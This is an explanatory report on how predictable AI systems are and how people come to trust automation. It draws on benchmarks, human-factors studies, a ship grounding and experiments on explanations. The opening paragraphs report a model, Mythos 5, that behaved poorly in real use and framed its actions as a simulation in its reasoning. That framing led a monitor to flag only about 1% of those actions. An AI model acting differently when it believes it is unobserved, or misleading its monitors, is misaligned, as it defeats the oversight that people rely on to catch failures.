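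A decision made during the development of Mythos 5 shows how tests can miss a real difference between models. Anthropic trained two versions, one with tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries and one without. These included impossible tasks that rewarded the model for giving up. The version trained without the tasks did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. This meant that the tests couldn't tell the two versions apart, which is different from showing that they were equally safe. Employees found the version without the tasks much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls leaving out the tasks a mistake, and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

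Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model and its tests, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes this change in its rating to the greater uncertainty that the incidents caused. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

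Anthropic has added the conditions of the incidents to its pre-release tests, and expects that other gaps remain. It also relies more on monitoring models while they work. Because these cases are real, monitoring avoids some of the difficulty of building realistic tests. But it only works if the monitors detect failures, and they may fail in the same cases as the model they watch. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model's written reasoning described everything as a simulation, and the monitor had treated that description as true. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half of the actions.

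## Predicting when a system will fail

A hospital that knows a program misreads one scan in ten still doesn't know which scans a doctor should recheck. Tests and records of use measure how often a system fails over many cases, but the doctor has to decide about one patient.

People who call a system predictable can mean three things. They may mean that they can forecast its average performance, such as next month's error rate, or that they can forecast whether it will succeed on a particular case. Or they may mean only that using it has given them a possibly mistaken sense of what it can do.

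A system's average performance is usually the easiest thing to forecast. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, publishes an index of their capability on one continuous scale, and anyone can extend the trend to guess how next year's models will do overall. But an average is little help in predicting a single case. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that scored 79.8% on problems from an American mathematics competition. They write that nobody can use this figure to estimate the model's chance of solving a particular problem from the competition, even one known to be very easy. The average is also a poor predictor of the model's scores on other mathematics tests.

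### Two programs with the same failure rate

Suppose two programs each process 1,000 insurance claims and get 100 of them wrong. The first program's mistakes are all among 150 handwritten claims, which anyone can recognize at a glance. The second program's mistakes are scattered at random across all 1,000 claims, so no feature of a claim helps predict whether the program will get it wrong.

| | Patterned program | Random program |
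|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10% | 10% |
| Claims to check to catch every mistake | 150 | 1,000 |
| Time needed, at ten minutes a claim | 25 hours | About 167 hours |
| Mistakes left after checking only 150 claims | 0 | About 85 |

The programs are equally reliable, but the random one saves its users work only if checking a claim is quicker than processing it.

The staff need to know that the patterned program's mistakes are confined to handwritten claims, but they don't need to know why it struggles with handwriting. Their evidence is that it made no mistakes on the other 850 claims. By the rule of three, that record is still consistent with about three mistakes in the next 850. They also need enough failures to distinguish a real pattern from a coincidence. If a program had made only three mistakes, its users could easily find something that those claims happened to share.

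Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that it is better for a system to fail more often in ways people can foresee than less often in ways nobody can. This does not apply everywhere, because the better choice depends on how much harm a mistake does.

If a program made only 20 mistakes but made them at random, an insurer that could tolerate none would have to check all 1,000 claims, so it would do better with the program whose mistakes follow a pattern. An insurer that could accept 20 mistakes would avoid 150 checks by choosing the more reliable program.

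### Forecasts with probabilities

Few systems fail within such a neat group, so forecasters usually attach a probability to each case. Their probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the forecast event happens. Suppose a program gives 500 of its answers a 95% chance of being right and another 200 a 70% chance. It is calibrated if 475 of the 500 and 140 of the 200 turn out to be right. If only 100 of the 200 are right, it is overconfident about those answers by 20 percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues measure miscalibration by weighting each group's gap by its size:

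average gap = (500/700) × 0 + (200/700) × 20 ≈ 5.7 percentage points

(People also speak of calibrating trust, which concerns how far a person trusts a system and doesn't require anyone to state a probability.)

A calibrated forecast can still be useless for deciding what to check. For the random program, a forecast of a 90% chance of success on every claim would be perfectly calibrated. For the patterned program, a forecaster could say 100% for typed claims and 33% for handwritten ones, since the program got 50 of the 150 handwritten claims right. These forecasts are also calibrated, but they separate successes from failures, which researchers call discrimination. Researchers can measure it with the kind of score the pneumonia project used, which compares the forecast for each success with the forecast for each failure. The success has the higher forecast in 94% of the patterned program's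 pairs and the rest are ties, while all of the random program's pairs are ties.

The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, with success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better:

patterned: 0.85 × (1 − 1)² + 0.05 × (1 − 0.33)² + 0.10 × (0 − 0.33)² ≈ 0.03

random: 0.90 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.10 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

### What users expect of a model

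Most users have no such probabilities, so they judge whether a system will fail by how hard the task looks. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) tested how well that works. It compared models of different sizes from several families, including some trained further with human feedback. Tasks that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But even with the larger models, there was no range of easy tasks where users could rely on the models to make no mistakes or on human checkers to catch them.

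In the Universitat Politècnica de València's press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, the researcher José Hernández-Orallo described this as a mismatch between the models' performance and people's perception of difficulty. Much of the unreliability in the paper's title is therefore a lack of predictability. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, commenting on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, noted that the larger models tended to do better on difficult tasks. They also tended to give plausible wrong answers when they could have avoided the question.

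The researchers later collected dozens of examples of the same problems in four newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Since they chose the examples, the collection shows that such failures still happened but not how often.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise after seeing what a model gets right or wrong. They collected 19,000 examples across 79 tasks and found that people generalise consistently enough for a program to predict their judgements, but that the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the tasks people chose to give them.

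For example, suppose a weak model can do 600 out of 1,000 tasks. Its users have often seen it fail, so they give it only 400 tasks, and it gets 4 wrong. A stronger model can do 900, and its users are impressed enough to give it 900 tasks, but it gets 50 wrong. Switching to the stronger model adds 46 mistakes and 454 right answers, so it is a loss only if one mistake does more harm than about ten right answers do good.

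### Predicting success from what a task demands

In their 2025 work on general scales, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues replaced the user's impression of difficulty with 18 rubrics that rate a task's demands from 0 to 5 or more. Most of the rubrics cover abilities, such as logical reasoning, or fields of knowledge. For example, a puzzle about what someone falsely believes may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

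A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers ran 15 models on the questions and used the results to estimate each model's abilities on the same scales. A model at level 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a new task that requires level 4. For more precise forecasts, the researchers trained a program called an assessor to predict a model's success from the ratings.

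The assessors predicted success on individual questions better than programs trained on the questions without the ratings did. Their advantage was greatest on new tasks and tests, where a plain success rate is least informative.

One of the rubrics rates volume, because a long task can be hard even if every part is easy. If a model gets a simple sum right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get ten sums in a row right only about 82% of the time. Someone who saw only the final score might wrongly conclude that the model was weak at arithmetic.

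These ability profiles give only a limited explanation of failures. Saying that a model failed because its logical reasoning is weak may mostly restate that it fails on tasks that need a lot of logic. The restatement is still useful if it holds for new tasks, as it did here. But the ratings cover only demands that have a rubric, so they would miss a failure that depended on something else, such as whether the model detected signs that it was being tested.

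*Scales++* (2025) instead uses the scales to choose a small set of questions to stand in for a whole test. Estimating a system's average score then takes fewer questions, but this doesn't help a user predict whether the system will fail in a particular case.

### Several dimensions of reliability

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as web browsers and databases, so they can fail in more ways than a model that answers a single question. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University divide an agent's reliability into four dimensions, including predictability, although many people use "reliability" to mean only the success rate.

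| Dimension | What it covers | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Getting the same result when repeating a task | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Coping with faults and changes of wording | Simulated errors, altered data formats and paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Stated confidence that matches results | Asking the agent for its confidence after each task |
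| Safety | Keeping to rules, and limited harm when it breaks them | A language model's review of each run |

One measure of consistency of results is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and an agent that solves every task half the time both have an accuracy of 50%, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0. Consistent failures can still be hard to recognise. Running a task again can expose an occasional mistake, because the answers differ, but not one that the agent makes every time.

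Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Most handled technical faults well, but some did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded.

Calibration clearly improved in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general ones, where some of the newest models did worse than earlier ones. An agent's stated confidence might therefore be accurate on average and still not help a user choose which results to check. Users of the random insurance program had this problem.

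The customer-service results rest on few tasks because other researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50. Those errors had made some agents look overconfident, because confident, correct answers were marked wrong when the answer key was wrong. The agents also stated their confidence only after finishing, which can help someone decide whether to check a report but is too late to prevent a mistaken refund.

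### How often models guess

A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know gives its users a direct warning. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of this with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a revised version with harder questions. The firm calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate":

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

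The rates differ widely between leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra's was 59% in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives October rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Models that know more do not necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers despite its 59% rate, and Carbon answered more questions correctly than Argon but also guessed more often.

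Someone reading an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is a different figure. It can be worked out approximately from the published scores:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 21% |

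Argon's users would see few wrong answers but get no full answer to half their questions. Opus 5.5 would give them more right answers but also about eight times as many wrong ones. These shares come from a deliberately difficult test and would probably be lower for everyday questions.

Developers can influence how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards models for attempting every question. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering adds p − (1 − p) to its expected score, so guessing raises that score only when p is above one half.

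Guessing rates can also change quickly between releases. On the older set of questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, then lowered the figure to 2% the same day (Fortune, 2026). The 2% and 51% figures can't be measures of the same thing, so a hallucination rate means little without its definition and the questions used.

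### Whether the forecasts needed the models' internals

None of these forecasts required looking inside a model. The assessors used the model's earlier results and ratings of the task, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents how confident they were, and Artificial Analysis counted answers. This is evidence against the Scientific American essay's inference from "unexplainable" to "unpredictable", at least for predicting how often a model will succeed on a given kind of task.

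Knowing how a model works can still help when there is no record to learn from. The pneumonia researchers, for example, foresaw the danger to people with asthma by reading rules. People can sometimes work out a simple model's output by following the steps themselves. Nobody can do that with a large language model, so its users rely on predictions based on its behaviour, which they need to recheck when the developer releases a new version.

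## How operators come to trust automation

Most people who supervise a machine have no reliable forecast of when it will fail, so they decide how much to rely on it by how much they trust it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, were measuring that trust decades before trust in chatbots became a question. Many of the people they studied were pilots, drivers or operators of industrial plants. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) brought this work together.

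Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour. People's beliefs about a machine shape their trust in it, trust shapes what they intend to do, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because they have too much else to do.

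On this account, trust guides how much operators rely on a machine when it is too complex for them to understand completely, or when something happens that no procedure covers. Trust therefore partly substitutes for understanding, and someone who fully understood the machine would need less trust. IBM claims nearly the opposite, that trust relies on understanding. The two claims are easier to reconcile than they seem, because knowing how a machine works is one of the things trust can be based on.

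### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See sort the information behind trust into three kinds. Performance is what the machine does and has done, which corresponds roughly to reliability, although Lee and See also include predictability. Process is how the machine works and whether its algorithms suit the situation, which corresponds roughly to transparency. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

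Process and transparency match least closely, because operators form ideas about how a machine works whether or not anyone has told them. Lee and See describe people inferring the process from the performance, and the designer's purpose from the process. For example, if a controller has kept a tank at the right temperature all year, its operator may conclude that it responds to the tank's temperature, when it may only follow a timetable that happened to suit the weather. The operator then seems to have two grounds for trust, a good record and a sound mechanism, but has evidence only for the record.

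According to Lee and See, trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one. Stable trust is good for the operator only as long as the machine is trustworthy.

### An operator at a paper mill

An operator's trust can match a machine's overall reliability and still be too high or too low for a particular task or time. Imagine an automatic controller at a paper mill that adjusts the paper's moisture and thickness equally often. In normal operation, it gets 99% of the moisture adjustments and 91% of the thickness adjustments right, or 95% overall. For ten minutes after the mill switches to another grade of paper, it gets only 60% of the thickness adjustments right. Treating the operator's trust as the success rate she expects is a simplification, but it makes the possible mismatches easy to see.

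- Calibration is the match between her trust and what the controller can do. If she expects 95% from the controller as a whole, she is well calibrated in ordinary running.
- Functional specificity is the degree to which she trusts each function separately. If she expects 95% from both, she trusts the thickness control too much and the moisture control too little.
- Temporal specificity is the degree to which her trust follows changes from moment to moment, so that it falls after a change of grade and recovers ten minutes later.
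- Resolution is how finely her trust distinguishes levels of capability. If her expectation for thickness falls from 91% to 88% while the true rate falls to 60%, she has noticed the problem, but a drop of 31 points has moved her trust by only 3.

An operator could therefore be right about the controller on average and still leave it running during its worst ten minutes. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call this kind of overreliance "misuse", and the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse". It would be disuse if she adjusted the moisture by hand and did it worse than the controller. As real examples of misuse and disuse, Lee and See mention pilots who did not take over while the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost some of the benefit.

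False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often forget how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of faults and sounds wrongly in only 1% of the checks where nothing is the matter. If 1 check in 1,000 involves a fault, then 100,000 checks will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones:

P(fault | alarm) = 99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9%

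Ten out of eleven of the device's alarms are false, although it could fairly be described as "99% accurate". Operators who learn to ignore the alarms are right most of the time, which makes the habit dangerous.

Parasuraman and Riley also use the word "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a task without regard to how this affects the performance of the people left in charge. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse, so an operator's misplaced trust is sometimes the designer's or manager's mistake.

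### Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant

In the best-known experiments on how such trust develops, reported in Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. Raw milk flowed from a vat through a heater. Milk that came out between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counted as pasteurised, hotter milk was burnt and discarded, and cooler milk went back to the vat. Operators tried to pasteurise as much as possible, and could set the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. Muir and Moray introduced faults and had the operators rate their trust.

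The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Operators used automation they trusted and worked by hand when they distrusted it, and the more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. (Ferrario and Loi later made low monitoring part of their definition of trust.) Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component also spread to its other functions, but not to a separate component. In Lee and See's terms, trust was specific to the component but much less so to the function.

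People who tend to trust automation don't always monitor it poorly. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which, in one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 19%. The scale measures a general tendency, which may have little to do with how someone treats a particular machine.

Muir and Moray also tested a theory about the order in which trust develops. Muir had taken it from research on close personal relationships, which held that people first find a partner's behaviour predictable, then come to see the partner as dependable, and finally have faith in them. Operators therefore rated whether they could predict the pump's behaviour from moment to moment, whether they could count on it to do its job, and whether it would cope with future situations. At several stages, the researchers checked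 which of these ratings best predicted overall trust.

The order was the reverse of what was expected. Faith was the best predictor of trust at the beginning, then dependability, and finally predictability. Operators seemed to trust the pump on faith at first and collect evidence afterwards. If so, their early trust could hardly have been warranted, however good the pump was.

### A replication without the leap of faith

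A replication by a team led by Jieun Lee, published in 2021, did not reproduce this order, and FORRT's entry on *Trust in automation. Part II*, in an online atlas of replications, lists it as failed. Lee's thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), gives the fullest account. Twelve male students in Japan operated a reprogrammed version of the plant. Three let it crash and were excluded from the analysis, leaving nine. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each rating could account for by itself.

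| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Main experiment, faultless pump | 69% | 90% | 52% |

In an earlier experiment, dependability was the best predictor of trust at every stage, so there was no sequence to explain. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, by Long, Lee and colleagues, reports two more experiments, one with engineering students like those in the original study. Dependability was again the best predictor at first, but predictability and faith became important later, which fits neither Muir's theory nor its reversal.

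It would be rash to replace the old order with a general rule about dependability. With nine people, the 90% in the first row is compatible with anything from about 59% to 98%, and the 45% for faith with anything from about zero to 85%. The original study had only six participants by Lee's count, so the evidence for its order was also weak. The wording of the questions may matter too. "Can you count on the pump to do its job?" is so close to "Do you trust the pump?" that we should expect the answers to agree.

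Lee's students left the pump on automatic 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original study. Lee suggests that people have become used to automation, or that these students doubted their own ability to run the plant. The correlation between trusting the automatic pump and using it was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. Among the engineering students in a later study in the thesis, the correlation was 0.09, too small to distinguish from zero. Trust and use may be less closely linked than the 1996 results suggested.

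The students' trust depended on what they saw on the display rather than on what the pump was doing, even though the pump affected their results. Some faults were in the pump, which might deliver 10% more than the operator asked for, and others were only in the display. When the display was erratic, average trust fell from 83 to 75 out of 100, but display faults had no clear effect on how much milk the students pasteurised. The constant pump fault cut that score from about 95% to 91% without clearly affecting trust. The highest average trust rating, 85, went to a pump with an erratic response and an accurate display, one point above the pump with no faults. Small samples can hide modest effects, but the engineering students showed the same pattern.

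### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

Operators can also keep trusting a machine after it has failed if its display stays steady. On 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Without satellite signals, the GPS unit switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading and ignores drift from wind and current. The unit chirped for one second and showed "DR" and "SOL" on a small screen. The autopilot's software did not recognise the change and continued to steer by the estimated positions as if they came from satellites.

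Wind and sea slowly pushed the ship to the west. On the evening of 10 June it ran aground near Nantucket Island with 1,509 people on board, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers still plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the GPS. The master repeatedly came to the bridge and looked at the plotted positions and the radar map. Both relied on the GPS, so they showed the ship on its intended track. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS was also using dead reckoning, with the same speed and compass data, the two agreed almost perfectly and the alarm did not sound. The ship also carried an independent radio system, Loran-C, which gave the correct position at the site of the grounding,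 but the NTSB concluded that the officers had not deliberately cross-checked it against the GPS during the voyage.

The officers also had warnings from outside the electronics. The chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes and took it for the right one, but it was probably marking a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also did nothing when lookouts reported red lights and, later, blue and white water ahead.

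The crew kept trusting the GPS after it had stopped performing well enough to justify that trust, partly because of their experience with earlier failures. They could usually recognise those because the radar map jumped about and the alarm sounded. This time, the voyage looked normal despite the failure.

The NTSB thought the officers probably did not know what the alarm compared. If they had known, they could have worked out that its silence meant nothing when the GPS lost its satellites. But they could have discovered the error without understanding the whole system or knowing the cause, by checking the Loran-C. Although they understood the letters on the GPS screen and had seen them before, they all testified that they had not noticed them on this voyage.

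The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, the second officer's failure to act, and deficiencies in the system's design and operating procedures. The autopilot's manufacturer said it had been told that Loran-C would back up the GPS, but not that the GPS would switch to dead reckoning. The two devices were unsafe together even though each did roughly what its designers intended.

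### What trust questionnaires measure

After an accident, investigators can reconstruct how far people relied on a machine, but trust is harder to observe, so researchers usually ask people about it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the methods, identifies sixteen types of self-report and names a twelve-item checklist by Jian and colleagues (2000) as the most used. Some of the checklist's items concern trust, such as whether the system is reliable, and others distrust, such as whether it is deceptive. Researchers often reverse-score the distrust items and combine all twelve into a single number.

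*Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared the checklist with a questionnaire that Chancey and colleagues had adapted to measure performance, process and purpose. It reanalysed the answers of 129 students who had filled in both during flight-simulator experiments. The two questionnaires were only weakly related. In one of the experiments, a heavier workload lowered trust as measured by the Chancey questionnaire but not as measured by the checklist, so a researcher's conclusion could have depended on which questionnaire they used.

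Much of the mismatch came from the distrust items, which did not predict any of the three parts of the other questionnaire. Yamani and colleagues found that trust and distrust were separate factors rather than two ends of one scale. In *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues found the same for AI in an online experiment where 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy systems. This makes a combined score hard to interpret. Suppose someone rates both trust and distrust at 6 out of 7. Reversing the distrust rating turns it into a 2, and if the two halves count equally, the average is 4. Someone with no strong feelings, who answers 4 to everything, gets the same score. The first person might use the system constantly and check every result, while the second might never open it.

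In the simulator studies, researchers knew how reliable the automation was and could compare operators' trust with it. Surveys of whole populations don't allow this comparison. Lee and See describe a questionnaire in which 501 Americans were more trusting of other people in general than 1,136 Japanese respondents were. One explanation is that stable, committed relationships in Japan reduce the need for general trust. The difference doesn't prove that Americans are more trustworthy.

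The same caution applies to surveys of trust in AI, which don't measure whether that trust is justified. If 70% of adults in one country and 40% in another said they trusted AI, the survey wouldn't show which country, if either, had judged well. A question about "AI" names no system or task, so there is no success rate to compare the answers with. A question about one product would still measure only people's opinion of it, which might not change the day after a faulty update. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness people perceive. People judge by cues that may be irrelevant or easy to miss, and their judgements influence other people's. Thousands of respondents can therefore share a mistaken judgement, as everyone on the bridge of the Royal Majesty did about the ship's position. Finding out which country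 had judged better would require testing the systems that people in each country actually use.

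## Experiments on explanations and appropriate reliance

In experiments on explanations, unlike in surveys of trust in AI, researchers know which of the system's answers are wrong. Participants typically make a series of decisions with advice from an AI model, and some also get an explanation of the advice. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting right advice is called underreliance. If understanding a system helps people trust it wisely, explanations should reduce both.

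### Apartment prices with the formula on show

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reported an early and unusually large test. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model, which multiplied each feature by a fixed number and added up the results. One version used two features, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another used eight. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. The versions made the same predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

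The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers measured two distances:

simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess at that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate of the price|

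People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions, so by one reasonable test they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. The model was more accurate than they were, so they would have done better to follow it more closely.

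The last apartment was chosen so that the formula would overprice it. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the predicted price. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result.

This result counts against the idea that transparency exposes errors, because the formula contained everything needed to find this one. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had designed the test case by using the formula's number for bathrooms to work out what kind of apartment the model would get wrong. The participants saw the same number but did not use it that way. Even a true and complete explanation of a system can fail to help someone who is busy with another task.

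Two more experiments suggest what went wrong. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, those who saw the formula corrected the large mistakes about as well as everyone else. The researchers also measured how far people moved towards the model's predictions. Someone who first says $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way. Seeing the simple formula made no clear difference to how far people moved, either.

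In the fourth experiment, with 800 people, the formula again made people worse at correcting the model, but the disadvantage essentially disappeared when they saw a warning in red that the mix of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The formula probably took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment. The warning is a limited remedy because someone has to know which cases are strange, and a model can also be badly wrong about an apartment that looks ordinary.

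### Studies of how much people feel they understand and trust

Many studies of explanations simply ask people how they feel about a system, without setting such traps. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Explainability would therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust (0.20 squared). They call the relationship "moderate" in their summary and "weak" in their analysis, and "weak" is correct by the thresholds they cite. The results varied a good deal between studies. Sixty measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, and the other thirty used methods such as interviews and observation.

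In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts of the kind that explainable AI produces, such as a heatmap over a circuit board and a ranking of the factors in a credit-risk model. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with an explanatory text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 whether they understood how the model behind the chart worked and whether they trusted its prediction. The text raised average perceived understanding by 0.35 points, to 3.96, and average perceived trust by 0.26 points, to 4.01. The results were much the same for the 75 participants who passed every attention check.

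People whose sense of understanding rose most also tended to gain the most trust, and the gain in perceived understanding statistically accounts for nearly all of the gain in trust. This is weaker evidence that people trust what they understand than it seems, because the same person rated the same page on both measures, and a generally good impression of the text would raise both ratings. Truss and colleagues mention that a logical-sounding text might create an illusion of understanding.

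Participants in this study didn't have to answer questions about the model or act on its predictions. If half of the predictions had been wrong and trust had risen by 0.26 points for all of them, people would have trusted the wrong predictions more too, and their ratings would have looked the same. Truss and colleagues recommend that later studies also measure comprehension, error detection and reliance.

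At least one of the texts contained evidence about performance as well as an explanation. Next to the heatmap of the circuit board, participants read that such heatmaps had made inspectors more accurate in an earlier study. That would be a reason for trust even for someone who didn't understand the heatmap. The circuit board also had the largest gain in perceived understanding of all seven charts.

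### Accurate information that wins trust for a bad model

Perceived trust in a model can rise even when the model deserves none. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. Its only rule is that Black men fail and everyone else passes. The model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8% of the time.

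The researchers divided 83 people into three groups, and each person judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had developed the model. Another also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. Every added item was correct, but none revealed the rule.

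People who saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. Their average trust score for the model was 25.3, compared with 16.8 among people who saw the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did in the other two groups, and nobody worked out the full rule.

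The percentages are rough because there were so few participants, but the direction is consistent across the measures of agreement and trust. One sentence could have explained this model completely, but the participants got charts that left it as opaque to them as before. Checking every statement in an explanation for accuracy would not have prevented this, because the problem was what the researchers had deliberately left out.

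### Following more advice without choosing better

Studies of behaviour avoid the weaknesses of questionnaires, but their results are easy to misread too. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the cars so that 75% of the advice was right.

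All four groups of 60 saw the overall advice. The first group saw nothing else. The second also saw a written explanation, the third also saw two separate assessments (one from the photographs and one from the technical details), and the fourth also saw both assessments with a written explanation for each.

| What people saw | Followed the advice | Followed it when it was right | Overrode it when it was wrong | Correct decisions |
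|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 65% | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| With separate assessments | 70% | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 69% | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| With both | 74% | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues measure appropriate reliance as the share of correct decisions, which rose from 61.8% to 66.9% with the additions. People followed right advice more often but caught fewer mistakes, which suggests that they had become more willing to follow advice in general rather than better at judging when to trust the system.

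To see how far simple agreement can go, imagine a person who never looks at the cars and accepts a fixed share f of the advice at random. Right advice leads to a correct decision when this person accepts it, and wrong advice does so when they reject it:

correct decisions = 0.75 × f + 0.25 × (1 − f) = 0.25 + 0.5 × f

If this person, who knows nothing about cars, accepts 74% of the advice, 62% of their decisions are correct. If they accept 84%, 67% are correct. Accepting more advice alone raises their accuracy by five percentage points, about the same as the difference between the first and last groups in the experiment.

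The real participants did know something, since they accepted right advice more often than wrong advice. Call the difference between those two rates their discernment, d. With advice that is 75% accurate, the formula becomes

correct decisions = 0.25 + 0.5 × f + 0.375 × d

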